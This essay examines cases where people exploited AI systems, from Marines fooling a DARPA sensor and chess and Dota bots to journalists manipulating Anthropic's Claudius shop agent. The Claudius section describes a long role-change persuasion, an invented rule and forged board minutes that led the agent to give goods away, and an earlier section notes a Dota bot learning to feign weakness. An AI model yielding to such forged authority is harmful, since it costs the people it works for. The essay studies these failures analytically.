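DARPA, the US military's research agency, built a sensor to warn soldiers of people approaching on foot. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells Paul Scharre's account of a test of the sensor, from his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach the robot and touch it without being noticed.

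All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding a stripped fir tree in front of him. The published accounts don't explain how the other three succeeded.

The sensor missed the somersaulting Marines because it had learned what a walking person looks like, and they no longer looked like one. It had no model of anyone's intentions, so the Marines didn't deceive it about theirs. Somersaulting towards a human sentry would be senseless, because the sentry would see them at once. The sensor's failure was one of perception, and the remedy is more varied training data.

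The somersaults are the best evidence that strangeness itself mattered, because the two Marines doing them were in plain view, whereas a box or a tree also hides a person's outline. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* describes the tricks as a variation on ordinary camouflage.

The story is thinly documented. Both articles draw on the same passage in Scharre's book, which relies on what DARPA official Phil Root told him. Neither article reports how often the sensor caught Marines who walked up normally on the day of the test. The sample of eight Marines is also very small. A sensor that catches 30% of intruders would miss eight in a row about 6% of the time, and because some of the Marines moved in pairs, there were fewer than eight independent attempts. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't indicate what such systems could do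 by 2023.

### Making a chess program refuse a draw

In 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top chess program, in a game with three minutes per player for all moves. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how he won.

1. Nakamura chose a poor opening and let Rybka advance its pawns until they blocked the board.
2. He gave up both rooks for less valuable pieces. Rybka was now ahead on material but had no way through.
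3. Under the rules of chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. As that limit approached, Rybka pushed a pawn to avoid the draw, which opened the board and was a serious mistake.
4. Rybka was very short of time and made a further error. Nakamura broke through and gave checkmate on move 271.

He also turned most of his promoted pawns into bishops instead of queens, which are far stronger. He was already winning, so he did this as a joke.

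Avoiding a draw hurt Rybka only because it misjudged the position, though the rooks given away were in a sense bait for a greedy opponent. Suppose a program rates a blocked position as three pawns in its favour when it is level, and rates a pawn push as two pawns in its favour when the push loses. A draw counts as zero, so the program pushes the pawn. With accurate ratings, it would take the draw. Rybka's failure therefore resembles KataGo's, and human players learned to exploit both.

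Copeland watched games like this one live and admits his memory of them is slightly shaky, but anyone can check this game's moves. He recalls that masters at first managed only draws, by blocking the board, and then found ways to win by trial and error because the program kept repeating its strategic mistakes. They were searching for an adversarial policy by hand, and nobody counted how many games it took.

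### Kasparov's strange openings

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, had tried a similar approach in 1997 against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In *IBM OWES MANKIND A REMATCH*, he explains that he followed the conventional advice for beating computers, which was to avoid early clashes, play slowly and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. He won the first of six games this way. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, none of his pieces ever went beyond the fourth rank, the limit of his own half of the board.

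Kasparov opened the third game of his match against Deep Blue by moving a pawn a single square, a rare choice. According to the chess reference page *Mieses Opening*, he did this because he expected Deep Blue to play the opening badly if it couldn't use its stored library of moves. The game ended in a draw. Kasparov wrote that his strategy never worked again after the first game, and he lost the match by 3.5 to 2.5.

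IBM's team had prepared for an opponent who would steer the game toward positions that computers usually play badly. They hired a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, to work on the program full time from August 1996, and Schaeffer and Plaat report extensive work on those types of position. Schaeffer and Plaat also think that Kasparov handicapped himself by choosing openings in which he had little experience. An adversary who plays strangely to get a program into positions it wasn't prepared for may also lose the benefit of their own expertise.

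Kasparov remembers it differently. He told Doggers in *Kasparov On Facing Deep Blue* that he had wanted "some kind of crazy opening, not my style", and that he lost only the two games in which he played a "normal" one. Both accounts can be true, because an opening can be normal for other players and unfamiliar to him. Six games are too few to tell whether he would have done better by playing more eccentrically or less.

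In Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the clearest failures of opponent modelling were his own. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, because he assumed Deep Blue had not overlooked the drawing line. It had, and his assumption lost him half a point.

In the last game Kasparov made the opposite mistake. He allowed Deep Blue to sacrifice a knight on e6, and later told Doggers that he "just believed it would never take on e6". Under the match contract, he could see only games that Deep Blue had played in official competitions, and it had played none since their previous match. Malcolm Pein, a chess master who bought the program ChessGenius for Kasparov's team, recalls that the team was convinced Deep Blue used that program's openings. Kasparov says he had seen ChessGenius retreat the knight. Deep Blue took on e6, a move that two members of IBM's team say had been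 in its library for weeks, and Kasparov resigned on move 19.

Soon after the match, Schaeffer and Plaat guessed instead that Kasparov had played two moves in the wrong order. He still says he doesn't understand why he chose the line. If his account is right, he had practised against an opponent that played differently from the one he faced.

### Over a thousand games against a Dota bot

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams, normally of five, try to destroy each other's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base throughout the game. In 2017 OpenAI built a bot for the one-against-one version that beat several top professionals. It then let visitors to a tournament try to beat the bot by any means possible, and they played over 1,000 games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) groups the methods that worked into three kinds.

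- Players drew newly arrived creeps into chasing them, again and again. Dozens of creeps ended up running around the map after the player, and the bot eventually lost its defensive tower.
- Players bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, which allowed an early kill.
- Highly skilled players landed several difficult spells in quick succession before the bot could grow stronger.

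Only the first of the three looks absurd, and the last is just good play. A fourth idea was absurd and failed: rushing at the bot with a courier, the unit that carries items, to distract it.

A professional player known as Pajkatt won a game against OpenAI's bot by buying a healing item unusually early. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who had that item so early. OpenAI then added the purchase to the bot's training.

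The bot also learned a deception. Two days after that loss, its developers noticed that the newest version lost a lot of health at the start of each game. They considered going back to an older version, then realised that the apparent weakness was baiting other bots into attacking too aggressively. Further self-play taught the bot to counter the trick. Self-play can therefore prepare an agent for feigned weakness, at least if the feint comes up during its training.

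### OpenAI Five meets the public

OpenAI's next system, OpenAI Five, played the five-player game with a limited choice of characters. It beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that OG opened with an unorthodox line-up, partly because people thought the system couldn't handle randomness, but still lost.

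A few days later OpenAI opened the system to anyone who wanted to play. When it announced the event, OpenAI said it had known the one-against-one bot was exploitable but didn't know whether Five was too. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports what happened over the four days.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3,193 |
| Games | 7,257 |
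| Games that humans abandoned | 3,140 |
| Games that humans won | 42 |
| Teams that won at least once | 29 |

OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins for its Dota 2 bot, Five, which gives a win rate of 99.4%. Some people had quit before the main game began. Without the abandoned games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* mistakenly pairs the 99.4% rate with the 4,075 wins.

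When OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played humans over three days, the first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports reports that the winner was Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, and also mentions accusations of cheating. One team won ten games in a row, almost a quarter of all the human wins. Only three other teams won three in a row, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

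ONE Esports describes how one team beat Five ten times. Its players took different paths to the enemy base and avoided fighting Five as a group. They killed Five's creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, which kept a rule protecting the base's buildings in effect. They used invisibility to escape and to attack buildings unseen, and bought items that destroy buildings quickly. Five was slow to defend the structure that decides the game.

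Five had played about 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older ones. It relied heavily on large group fights, and Berner and colleagues say that early versions fell behind when the other team refused to fight. The ten-game team probably won by forcing a type of game that Five had rarely practised. The team's tactics were sensible, and human teams also use them against each other, attacking on several paths and avoiding fights they are likely to lose. The most repeatable wins in the event therefore came from play that was unusual only compared with Five's training.

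OpenAI Five's learning was switched off during the event, as WIN.gg reports in *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a method that worked once could work again. Players also used internet forums to share what they found. OG had only two games to find a weakness.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works on hand-programmed bots. Brockman had an interest in that conclusion, but the counts support it. He also conceded that some parts of Five followed fixed scripts, a weakness that more training would not remove, though Five could still learn to deal with invisibility.

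### An AI shopkeeper among journalists

In these games, the systems could see most of what mattered and rely on fixed rules, but a shopkeeper has to decide whom to believe. Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs, a startup, had a version of Anthropic's Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. It could set prices, order stock and chat with customers. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the company's staff had grown tired of trying to trick Claudius, so it invited The Wall Street Journal's newsroom to try instead.

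Joanna Stern, a Journal columnist, tells the story in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. Claudius kept to its rules while only a handful of people could message it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined, and Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. Claudius finally announced a free-for-all that was meant to last a day.

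Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, then accused Claudius of breaking a nonexistent company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. Barry demanded that Claudius stop charging for goods, and Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

Anthropic replaced the model with a newer one and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. For a while Claudius refused discounts and special requests. Long came back with a forged document stating that the business existed to bring fun to the newsroom, and forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Seymour's authority and all for-profit sales. Seymour argued, then accepted the decision, and everything was free again.

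Huang and colleagues, who ran the coffee-bean market, cite this as a real example of a whimsical attack that a human seller would have dismissed. The Soviet story fits that description, but the invented rule and the forged minutes are ordinary fraud, and criminals also use fake instructions from senior managers against human staff. Even the Soviet story's effect is hard to judge, because 140 messages of patient argument might have worked without any mention of the Soviet Union. Barry's later claim may have worked partly because Claudius had just been giving things away.

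All these tricks exploited misplaced trust, so this is the case that best fits a failure of opponent modelling. Claudius treated its customers as honest colleagues. It had done the same at Anthropic, where it accepted without evidence one employee's claim that their whole part of the company had voted for a certain name for the chief executive.

According to To Vima, Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages filled the model's working memory until it lost track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this version had fewer safeguards than the models it sells. In its own account, Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to act like a friend who wants to be nice. Both versions of Claudius started out firm and gave in later, which fits the memory explanation but also a simpler one, that the journalists kept trying until something worked.

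Adding a supervisor, Seymour, did little to fix the problem. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic notes that Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request helped more. A similar rule requiring a human to confirm any change to who was in charge might have stopped the boardroom coup.

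### Traffic cones and cautious cars

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Each car stayed there until someone removed the cone. Ordinary road users have no reason to do this, but it served the protesters' aim of getting the taxis off the streets.

Stopping is a reasonable response to an unexplained object on the car, and the protesters were counting on that. In Chicken, a driver who always stops guarantees a payoff of 0 against anyone, however reckless, but 0 was exactly what the protesters wanted the taxis to get. A human driver would understand at once that the cone was a prank. Even a car with perfect perception and a perfect opponent model, though, might have no safe way to shake off the cone, so the company could still need to send a person to remove it.

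Worst-case planning protects an agent only against outcomes its designer counted as harms. If the designer counted collisions but not blocked streets, an adversary can block streets with almost no effort.

### How many attempts failed?

People retell the Marines' test because a giggling cardboard box beat a military sensor. Had the sensor caught all eight, the story would probably not have made it into a book. This selection can badly distort the impression that such stories give. If a share s of all odd attempts succeed, and people are m times as likely to report a success as a failure, then the share of successes among the reports is

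sm / (sm + 1 − s).

Humans won roughly 1% of the completed games against OpenAI Five. If attempts succeed at that rate, and a success is 100 times as likely to be reported as a failure, about half of the published stories would be successes. A reader who took that share as the success rate would overestimate it by a factor of about fifty.

Unusual circumstances helped the known failures become public. OG and Kasparov were champions whose games many people watched, and OpenAI chose to mention the failed courier rush. Of these cases, only the OpenAI Five event has a full count of attempts, and even there nobody recorded how many teams tried something strange. According to GamesBeat, the 29 teams that won at least once won 24% of their games, but that figure is also inflated because it leaves out every team that used the same tactics and never won.

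Changes over time are hard to interpret. Claudius gave fewer unwise discounts later in Anthropic's experiment, partly because of better instructions, but Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had also begun to tire of asking for them.
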